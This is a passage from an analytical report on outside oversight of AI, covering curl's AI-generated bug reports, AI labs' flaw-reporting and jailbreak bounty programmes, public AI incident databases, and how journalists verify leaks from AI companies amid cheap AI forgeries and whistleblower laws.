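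Money is an even weaker explanation for the later flood. By April, when curl no longer paid for reports, people were sending it twice as many as they had when a report could earn them thousands of dollars.

The move to GitHub may partly explain why February was quiet. Stenberg wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new page yet. If that were the whole explanation, the slop should have come back when the team returned to HackerOne, but it didn't. The team still banned someone in August whose AI had badly misled them, but Stenberg treated the case as a reminder of an era that had mostly passed.

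Better tools explain more of the improvement than curl's changes to its bounty do. In April, Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they had noticed the same change, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, said they had. The poll was informal, and people with nothing to report had less reason to answer, but curl's changes to its own bounty could not have improved the reports that Firefox received. The reports Microsoft received also improved, although the company kept paying bounties. It paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026).

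Good AI tools already existed when the slop was at its worst. In October 2025 curl's maintainers finished working through 809 possible problems that two specialised tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in its code. According to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, about 15% were real problems, though not all of those were vulnerabilities. The maintainers worked directly with people who knew the tools well, while the slop came from people who often couldn't judge what their chatbot had told them. By spring 2026 ordinary users could apparently get results that had needed specialists half a year earlier.

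The most likely reason is that newer tools can test a claim before anyone sends it. Stenberg notes that building a reproducer used to be really complicated for reporters and now takes "a prompt or two". If a tool writes a reproducer and runs it, the test will fail when the reported function does not exist. Careful senders can do even better. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to examine the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their 59 reports led to 38 fixes and 33 CVE numbers.

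If this explanation is right, newspapers should not expect their tip lines to recover in the same way, because no tool can test a claim about a conversation by running code. Better models might make a tip more convincing without making it more likely to be true.

### Overload without slop

Microsoft's queue for outside reports went through a similar change on a much larger scale. Ellis learned of it from *The AI Submission Surge*, a talk by Joe Miller about running that queue. Submissions rose tenfold, from about 1,000 a month to about 10,000. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen to 24%, but that is still about 2,400 a month, more than twice the total Microsoft received before the rise.

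Microsoft had also begun to find flaws in its own software faster than it could fix them. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a recorded meeting in May about Mythos, an Anthropic model that Microsoft was using on its own code. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing software. A manager described "a mad dash" to catch up, even though these findings came from Microsoft's own use of the model rather than from outsiders seeking rewards.

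The same imbalance interrupted one of the main sources of money for open-source security. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies have funded since 2012, had paid rewards for curl and other projects, but it has since paused new submissions. HackerOne, without blaming slop, said that AI was helping people discover more vulnerabilities and that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted", according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Before the pause, 80% of the fund's payouts rewarded discoveries and 20% supported fixes.

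Node.js, which had relied on the fund, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. It was among the projects where reports had not risen during 2025, so it lost its rewards without having had curl's slop problem. A flood of reports to one project can therefore harm another that depends on the same funder.

Checking reports now costs far more than sending them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes. Contrast Security sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But even if each review took three minutes instead of thirty, reviewing all the findings would cost about 40 times as much as the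 scan.

AI slop overloaded curl in 2025. Better tools mostly ended the slop within a few months, but the overload continued because those tools also made real problems easy to find. A disclosure channel set up to handle only fake reports would have been unprepared for most of 2026.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

All of these reports concerned ordinary software, even when AI wrote them. Outsiders also find flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon when it should refuse. Reporting such a flaw to the company is a direct way for outsiders to oversee AI, but it is harder to organise than curl's reporting process.

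Reproducing a flaw in an AI model is less conclusive than reproducing one in ordinary software. A chatbot may give a forbidden answer once in fifty tries, so a failed attempt does not refute the report, and a single success is little evidence of how often the problem occurs. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Repairing the flaw may mean retraining the model or adding a filter, and neither is certain to stop a slightly different prompt. The original prompt may also work on other companies' models, in which case those companies need to know too.

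In a 2025 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting software security practices to these problems. Researchers would follow agreed rules and submit their findings on a standard form. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to people who investigate those flaws in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

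Curl's experience supports parts of this plan but suggests problems with others. A standard form makes reports easier to compare, but AI can fill it in with invented details. The form would help more if it required the exact prompts, the model version and the number of successful attempts, which the company could test automatically. Accepting a wide range of flaws would let in problems that a narrow programme misses, but it would also produce more arguments about what counts. Even with four severity levels and decades of practice, curl's maintainers spend much of their time deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. Shared infrastructure could spread a false report to a dozen companies as efficiently as a true one, unless somebody checked it first.

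AI laboratories started with narrower programmes. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it paid for reports of ordinary security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic began to offer rewards for jailbreaks that work across many subjects, at first only to invited researchers. Requiring an invitation prevents most low-quality AI-written reports, but it also excludes outsiders who happen to notice something important.

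No AI laboratory appears to have published a record like curl's, showing how many flaw reports it received and what share were real. Companies more often announce how much they have paid in rewards, as Microsoft did, but that total leaves out reports that staff rejected or never opened. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether slop has overloaded the laboratories' own channels, or how many real warnings the laboratories have missed. A laboratory could publish its monthly number of reports, the share that were valid and its usual reply time without revealing any working jailbreaks.

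## How good a picture of AI harm do public incident records give?

AI companies publish little about the failures people report to them, so anyone who wants an overview of AI harm has to piece it together from public sources, mostly the news. Two organisations maintain public records for this purpose. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose human editors write each entry from published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort news articles.

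In mid-November 2026 the highest entry number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1,828. In early December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries. Both cover the same world, so most of the gap must come from how they are compiled.

### From article to entry

Anyone can send the AIID an article through a web form. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an editor to check that the article describes a specific event in which someone suffered harm or nearly did. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event already has an entry, the editor attaches the article to it. Otherwise the editor creates one with a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, and tags who built the system, who used it and who was hurt.

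On 2 September 2026, for example, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that prosecutors in Taipei had indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The group allegedly used voice cloning to take at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million, from more than 20,000 people. The story reached the AIID's front page as Incident 1824 on 14 November, more than ten weeks later. The incident's title includes the word "allegedly" because an indictment is only an accusation.

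AIM is much faster. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a service that collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards the ones that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article in a group, and the event gets the most common label. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them. The description mentions no human check of individual entries.

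In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. AIM counted this news twice, in two entries dated 12 September that the last step should have merged. It classed both as hazards because the executives were warning of harm that might come. The AIID's editors would probably not have added an entry, since their guide excludes forecasts and general warnings.

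Warnings make up a good part of AIM's total, so the total is not a count of harms alone. Of the 17 newest entries in early December, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded somebody's warning. One was from Elon Musk about human extinction, and another was from the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes.

AIM also splits long-running stories into several entries. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. On 1 December, for example, AIM recorded New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok's sexualised images as a new incident, although the scandal was almost a year old. The AIID's editors treat a lawsuit as a later stage of the original event and normally add it to the existing entry.

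### How the news shapes the record

Neither record can include harm that no one has written about. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. They warn that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, that people submit only a small fraction of the published stories, and that almost all the submitted stories are in English. Large technology companies had built or used the system in 35% of the incidents. This could be because these companies cause much of the harm or because journalists write more about them, and the database can't separate the two explanations.

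The people who submit stories also have a large influence on the records. Most submit a single report, while a handful have submitted hundreds. One of these frequent submitters told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

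The Kosovo entries show how much one editor can change the data. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political influence. A reader who didn't know about this search might conclude that political deepfakes had suddenly become far more common in Kosovo than elsewhere. But the search also added events that the international press had mostly ignored, and a similar search in another small country might find just as many.

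AIM draws on news from more countries. Its newest entries in early December included events in Greece, Denmark, Switzerland, South Korea and Egypt. This reduces the bias towards English. The preference for striking stories remains, because AIM takes its summaries from the higher-ranked outlets in each country.

Journalists' interests also change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the AIID's press reports by subject. Stories about robots were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then declined sharply, while self-driving cars stayed in the news and generative AI became the main subject after ChatGPT's release. The database also took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a data collection problem rather than a fall in incidents.

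The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from AIM's data. It sorted the coverage into 14 themes and found that some were gaining share of coverage, some came and went, and others were declining. A regulator who set priorities by these shares could neglect a problem just because journalists had lost interest in it.

Harm that builds up slowly is especially hard to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm's role began or when the harm ended, and an editor could count the scandal as one incident or as thousands. The AIID's entries therefore vary widely in size.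 One covers the Taiwanese scam with more than 20,000 victims, and another covers a Florida couple targeted by scammers who used a fake picture of their missing puppy.

Events that reach the record may arrive late. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a Reporting Lag page, which measures the time between an incident and the first published report of it. It doesn't measure the delay between that report and the creation of the database entry. The Taiwanese scam began in 2022, so its reporting lag could be about four years, with another ten weeks before an editor created the entry. Of the first 122 entries added to the database from May 2026, 47 had an incident date before 2026. Counts for the most recent months will therefore almost always be too low.

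### Why is the count rising?

The AIID is growing faster than it was a year ago. The table combines figures from the AIID's front page and Atherton's roundups (2025, 2026), using entry numbers to fill the gap between them.

| Period in which editors added the entries | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
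| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

Without the Kosovo entries, the total for May to July would be 133, still an increase. But these totals count entries by when editors worked on them rather than when the harm occurred. Counts by year of incident avoid that problem, but Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that they keep changing as editors add old events.

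The number of entries is roughly the product of four factors that the database doesn't provide: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, what share of the harm the press reports, and what share of those reports reaches the database. If entries rise by 50% in a year, use could have doubled while each use became 25% less likely to cause harm, with the last two shares unchanged. The same rise could also occur if use and harm stayed the same and journalists covered 50% more cases.

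*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

The mix of incidents is somewhat more informative than the total. According to Booth, reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Reports of malicious use grew much faster than the database as a whole, so a general increase in attention can't explain their growth. Journalists may have become especially interested in deepfakes, but the tools also became much better and easier to get, so more actual abuse probably explains a large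 part of the increase. The eightfold figure deserves some caution because a language model classified the incidents, and its developers had not fully validated it.

AIM appears to show the opposite trend. The OECD writes that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". But that share also depends on how much other AI news there is. If incidents rose by 50% while the total amount of AI news doubled, their share would fall by a quarter, even though more people had been harmed. A falling share therefore doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, any more than a rising count shows that it is becoming more dangerous.

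AIM's total isn't stable either. It fell from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 17,048 after two more days of news. This might be because the OECD is reprocessing older entries with its current method. The OECD's description gives the average number of new entries a day as both 10 and 30. The total grew by about 33 a day from 16 September to 2 December, which is closer to 30.

### Have invented events entered the records?

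A fabricated event could enter either record if it first fooled a news outlet, and it could enter the AIID if it fooled an editor directly. There is no well-documented case of a wholly invented event entering either one as a real incident. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because neither organisation appears to publish how many entries it has withdrawn or why. The AIID has a page of flagged reports, but a flag can mean anything from a wrong date to a hoax.

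The AIID's rules give some protection against false reports. Editors prefer official documents and independent reporting, and they avoid untraceable screenshots. If later reporting undermines an entry, for example because a forensic report turns out to be forged, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause work on it, revise it or, if necessary, remove it. They also warn that a deepfake detector's output may not be enough to establish that AI made something. But the database records allegations without judging whether they are true, so a false accusation that a newspaper reports accurately could qualify.

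AIM is more exposed to errors in press reports. The OECD states that it does not verify the information it takes from the press. AIM's models write the summary when an entry first appears, and AIM stops adding articles to the entry after four days. If a newspaper withdrew a story a week later, the correction would probably not reach the original entry and might create a second entry.

The more likely error is that a record misstates AI's role in a real event. Richards and colleagues describe Incident 597, in which students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Something of the kind probably happened, since some students and staff reported seeing the images in private chats. But the police had not recovered any of them, so nobody could examine them to establish how they were made.

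Genuine material can also be mistaken for a deepfake. In March 2026 Grok reportedly identified a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake, which the AIID recorded as an error by Grok. If journalists had believed the chatbot, the AIID might have recorded the video as a deepfake incident instead. Many of its titles therefore describe material as "purportedly" AI-generated, but someone turning the entries into a chart can easily drop that word.

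Events that never happened differ from real events that involve fake material. In April 2026, an apparently AI-generated picture misled officials in the South Korean city of Daejeon who were searching for an escaped wolf. That entry belongs in the record because the officials really did act on the false picture. Such cases now make up much of the database. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries, attributes around half of those entries to systems that generate images, video or voices.

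This growth makes the record less useful for overseeing AI companies, even if every entry is accurate. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press names Meta but usually can't say which tool the scammers used. Companies that make image and voice generators may therefore contribute to many incidents without being named in any of the entries.

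Yet incidents with no known developer or user can still prompt a political response. Richards and colleagues found that these incidents, which mostly involved deepfakes, produced some of the strongest demands for new laws. After Incident 597, parents organised, the police investigated and campaigners called for legislation, although nobody had identified the software.

### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

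Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was responsible. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

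However, AI was indirectly connected to the NSA's outage. Organisations were rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found, part of the same surge that filled curl's queue, and rushed fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of work.

The AIID's rules settle most of these cases. An outage counts as an AI incident only if there is evidence that an AI system helped cause it. The serious disruption from the grounded flights would not be enough on its own, and neither would public attention. The NSA case is harder, and careful editors could disagree about whether to include it. The agency might not have been making those repairs that week if AI had not found the flaws, so in one sense the outage would not have happened without AI. But the AI did its job correctly, and people chose how to carry out the repairs.

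This uncertainty arose without any fabrication, because outsiders lacked the technical logs and had to rely on statements from the organisations whose systems had failed. Paeth and colleagues point out that even those organisations may not have kept the necessary information, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. More reliable public information would help dispel rumours about such events, but it would not supply the missing logs.

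### Why companies don't share what they know

The largest gap in both records is the information that companies keep to themselves. The AIID copied the idea of an incident database from aviation, but the law requires US airlines to report accidents. AI companies had no such duty when the AIID began, so it had to rely on cases notorious enough for the press to cover, according to its *Initial Collection Methodology*. New laws require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

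McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has mostly not happened, and argues that legal liability is the main reason companies don't volunteer more. Someone suing for damages has to show they were harmed. An incident report describes harm and often its cause, and a court may order the company to hand it over, so the companies that understand a failure best have the strongest reason not to write it down.

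That risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar cases pending. McGregor notes that companies do collect complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which contain much of the same information but don't use the word "harm".

Companies' behaviour towards the AIID fits this account. Since 2023 its editors have tried to record official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had any response. When they read the tagged responses, 97% did not meet the AIID's definition. Some came from victims or lawmakers, for example, and others were remarks that a company had made only when a journalist asked. The remaining official statements revealed almost nothing about what the company had learned.

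Liability probably isn't the only reason companies stay silent, since people sue airlines too. Airlines have a legal duty to report accidents, and McGregor adds that aviation has a culture in which people can report a mistake without being punished for it. Companies may also stay silent to avoid bad publicity. They were silent before the surge in synthetic content. McGregor began work on the database in late 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, and companies' own records were missing from the start.

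McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would know no more than before, because the lawyers' task would be to keep the account of what went wrong inside the company.

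## Can journalists and whistleblowers still prove that a leak is real?

Information that AI companies keep to themselves can still reach the public if an employee leaks it. The person who receives the leak, often a journalist, has to establish that the source works at the company and that any documents are authentic. Documents used to help a great deal, because a convincing forgery took skill and time. In January 2026, an anonymous hoaxer showed that forgery now takes little of either.

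### The delivery-app hoax

On 2 January 2026, someone using the name Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession on the discussion site Reddit. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed large food delivery company. The writer alleged that the company slowed down ordinary deliveries so that paid priority ones looked faster, gave each driver a "desperation score", and hid the better-paid orders from drivers who would accept anything. The post received more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and over 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026).

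Casey Newton described what happened next in his technology newsletter, Platformer, in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. Newton wrote to the poster, who replied on the messaging app Signal nine minutes later. When he asked for proof of identity, the poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred out. The next morning, the poster sent an 18-page technical paper that was marked "Confidential" on every page and seemed to come from a behavioural economics group at Uber. Most of it described the AI system that calculated the desperation score, so the hoax imitated the kind of leak that AI oversight depends on.

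The paper fooled Newton at first. Its charts, diagrams and formulas looked like those in real AI papers, and he didn't have the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. The accusations were also easy to believe, because DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and Uber had used a secret tool, Greyball, to avoid regulators. Newton wanted a scoop, and the poster added to the pressure by mentioning that other reporters had the paper too.

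### How the hoax came apart

Newton became suspicious when he asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the paper and the poster answered "Not really". He uploaded the badge image to Google's Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark in images made with Google's own AI. It reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. Newton told the poster that he now needed a name and a LinkedIn profile. The poster said goodbye and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

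Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, rather than writing down sinister plans to exploit people and evade regulators.

Only the watermark check was technical. It settled whether the badge was real, but it worked because the hoaxer had used a Google tool and left the mark in place. The requests for a colleague and a name, and the engineer's reading, were ordinary reporting and would have worked whatever software the hoaxer had used. Tools that guess from style whether AI wrote a text were less help. The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post through several free detectors and got conflicting results, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*.

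Other people found problems without special tools. Reddit users noticed that the post was in much better English than the same person's replies to comments. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) pointed out that the badge read "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber". Harry Campbell, who founded a website for drivers, disputed one of the accusations in Restaurant Business' *Dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes nerve*, saying that customers who pay for priority do get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders. Campbell was verifying the claim itself, and his point would have counted against it even if a real engineer had made it.

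None of the outlets the poster contacted appears to have published the accusations as fact, but some coverage still helped them gain credibility. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, wrote that some news outlets "gave credibility to the allegations" before reporters exposed the hoax. Pringle's (2026) Fortune article, *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim*, described the accusations as unverified and mentioned Platformer's finding, but mostly repeated them. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* noted that The Verge had published a short item asking readers which company they thought the post was about, and left it unchanged after its own reporter concluded that AI had probably written the post.

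The hoax also used up reporters' time. Platformer, The Verge and Hard Reset each corresponded with the poster and had to discover the deception separately. Newton estimates that AI can produce such a paper in minutes and a badge in seconds.

### Proof that exposes the source

Many honest sources would also have refused what Newton asked for. A real engineer might not name a colleague, because the colleague could tell a manager. To a reporter, this refusal looks the same as a hoaxer's. The poster exploited the resemblance by complaining that other news organisations wanted more personal information than was safe to give.

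A made-up example shows how cheap forgery makes this worse. Suppose one in five people who approach a reporter with such a story are genuine, so the odds are 1 to 4. Half of the genuine insiders can supply a badge and an internal paper. While forging these is hard work, only 2% of impostors do so. By Bayes' rule, receiving the documents multiplies the odds by

0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25.

The odds become 25 to 4, a probability of 86%. If AI lets half of the impostors send equally good documents, the multiplier falls to 1 and the probability stays at 20%, even though the honest insider has sent the same documents. To get back to 86%, the insider needs other evidence that is 25 times as common among genuine sources as among impostors, such as a colleague who will confirm the story or a video call from inside the office. Nearly all such evidence helps to identify the insider.

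Partly identifying a source can be almost as dangerous as naming them. For example, anyone who proved that they belonged to Grok's safety team would have been one of at most three people. Secure submission systems can conceal where a message came from, but they don't show that the sender works at the company.

A reporter's checks can expose the source too. In 2017 the news site The Intercept received a classified report about Russian hacking and showed a copy to US officials to check whether it was authentic. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the original. Investigators found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. A court sentenced Winner to more than five years in prison. AI companies can search their access logs much as the investigators did. A reporter can avoid this risk by describing a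 document to the company instead of showing it, but the company can then more easily give a vague answer.

Forged leaks are older than generative AI. Newton recalls the forged papers about George W. Bush's military service that CBS broadcast in 2004, and the mix of real and fake emails that Russian military intelligence released before France's 2017 election. He also thinks no good reporter would ever have published a story based on one document from an unknown source. If he is right, AI has changed the standard for publication less than the earlier decision about whether to spend a few days looking into a stranger's message. An honest insider whose message is passed over may never get a reply.

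### Fake contributors and floods of fake evidence

The clearest cases of deceived newsrooms involve people who offered articles, not leaks. They are still relevant to leaks because editors who have been deceived tend to ask everyone, including whistleblowers, for more proof.

*Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that at least six publications ran articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance writer who probably doesn't exist. Blanchard's Wired story, about couples who held their weddings in online games, quoted a Chicago officiant Tobitt could find no trace of. Each article gave Blanchard a published credit to show the next editor.

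Wired later admitted that the story had not been properly fact-checked and that a senior editor should have read it. Wired became suspicious when the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system needed. Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that an editor then tried two AI detectors, and both rated the text as probably human-written. Wired had to look more closely at the story's details to reach the right answer.

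Editors who caught Blanchard earlier did so by asking for details. Jacob Furedi of the magazine Dispatch received a pitch about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. He couldn't find the town, and Blanchard ignored his request to see the public records she had mentioned. Another editor rejected a pitch and made up an example of someone a good version might include, and Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that person.

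Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette, had also found supposed experts, possibly using false names, who sent AI-written answers to journalists' requests for comment. Major outlets quoted them uncritically, and several later removed or corrected the articles. Many journalists now check experts more carefully before quoting them. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor, began asking writers for identification from the people they interviewed. This is a sensible defence against invented interviewees, but an AI company's employee who wanted to stay anonymous could not provide identification.

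The operators of a Russian campaign known as Operation Overload make fake videos and pictures, then email newsrooms and fact-checkers to ask them to investigate. Investigating takes up the recipients' time, and publishing a correction brings the fake to more people's attention. In 2025 the Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech estimated that the campaign had sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024, or as many as 700 each on average.

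The delivery-app hoax had a similar effect on a small scale, although Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that it was probably just a prank. The hoaxer answered each reporter personally. AI agents could hold hundreds of such conversations at once, and a newsroom would find them much harder to filter than mass emails, which it can delete unread once it recognises the campaign.

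In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* revealed a longer deception. People apparently working from Iran had invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare pitches to editors. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

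How much this shows about editors depends on the outlet. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites NBC News' count of at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Middle East Monitor. On Daily Kos, one of them used a community section where anybody can post and staff don't review articles first. At least one of the names, "Michael Harrison," had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

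OpenAI thinks the Iranian operation and a Russian one it exposed at the same time closely resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI made more difference in the Iranian case. He told NPR that it produced writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. Both can be right, since inventing journalists is an old trick and fluent English used to be the difficult part. But an editor can accept an opinion article because the argument is good, without relying on the author for secret facts. The Iranian case therefore shows that editors often don't check who their contributors are, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a forged leak.

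The Russian operation is more relevant to leaks. Its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Other fake sources needed little AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that OpenAI had banned accounts in August connected to a supposed think tank in Israel that used real researchers' names. According to Cyber Security News, 34 of the 36 articles under experts' names on the think tank's website were copies.

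### What made AI insiders credible

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, said publicly that he had refused and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then reported on company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to take back the shares. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise.

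The papers would not have been hard to forge, even in 2024. But many former employees had been through the same process, so a reporter could ask several of them independently, and the company could not easily tell which one had talked. Kokotajlo put his name to the story and was willing to lose a fortune over it, which few hoaxers would do. OpenAI's response removed any remaining doubt.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Seven gave their names, and six, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Readers had reason to believe the six were real because named colleagues had signed alongside them. Readers also had to take less on trust than they would with a leak, since the signers mostly argued for better protections and made no detailed accusation about a particular product.

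Both groups were protected by their numbers. An employee who is the only person to have seen a failed safety test can't ask a colleague to confirm it, and the company would quickly work out who had leaked it. Easily made forgeries do the most harm to this employee, whose documents have to convince people without a second source.

Leaks from AI companies have nevertheless continued. The Washington Post's report on Grok's safety team, which relied on internal documents, came out the month after the delivery-app hoax. The report is some evidence that newspapers can still verify documents from AI companies, though one successful leak doesn't show how many others failed.

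### Legal protection for AI insiders

Someone who is safe from dismissal can risk giving a reporter or an official more proof. Laws against retaliation therefore make forgeries less of a problem, even though they don't help anyone detect them. The table shows the main measures for AI employees in the EU and the US.

| Measure | Who can use it | Where they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers connected to AI providers | The EU's AI Office | Open since November 2025 |
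| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks at developers of the largest models | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Congress, federal authorities or their employer | Bill, still in committee in June 2026 |

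The EU tool comes closest to addressing the conflict between proof and anonymity. An insider can send documents without giving a name, then answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists who may use it. Members of the public have a separate form that requires them to identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, so the AI Office has to judge anonymous reports only when they come through the insider channel.

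Unlike a newspaper, the AI Office can order the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents. It can therefore use an anonymous leak as a hint about what to ask for, and never needs to prove that the leaked copy is authentic. It has to word the request broadly, because asking for one memo by its title would reveal to the company what had leaked.

When the European Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, employees who broke a nondisclosure agreement to use it had no legal protection. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

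SB 53 is narrower. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the investigation. An employee who wanted to expose a smaller failure would often have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

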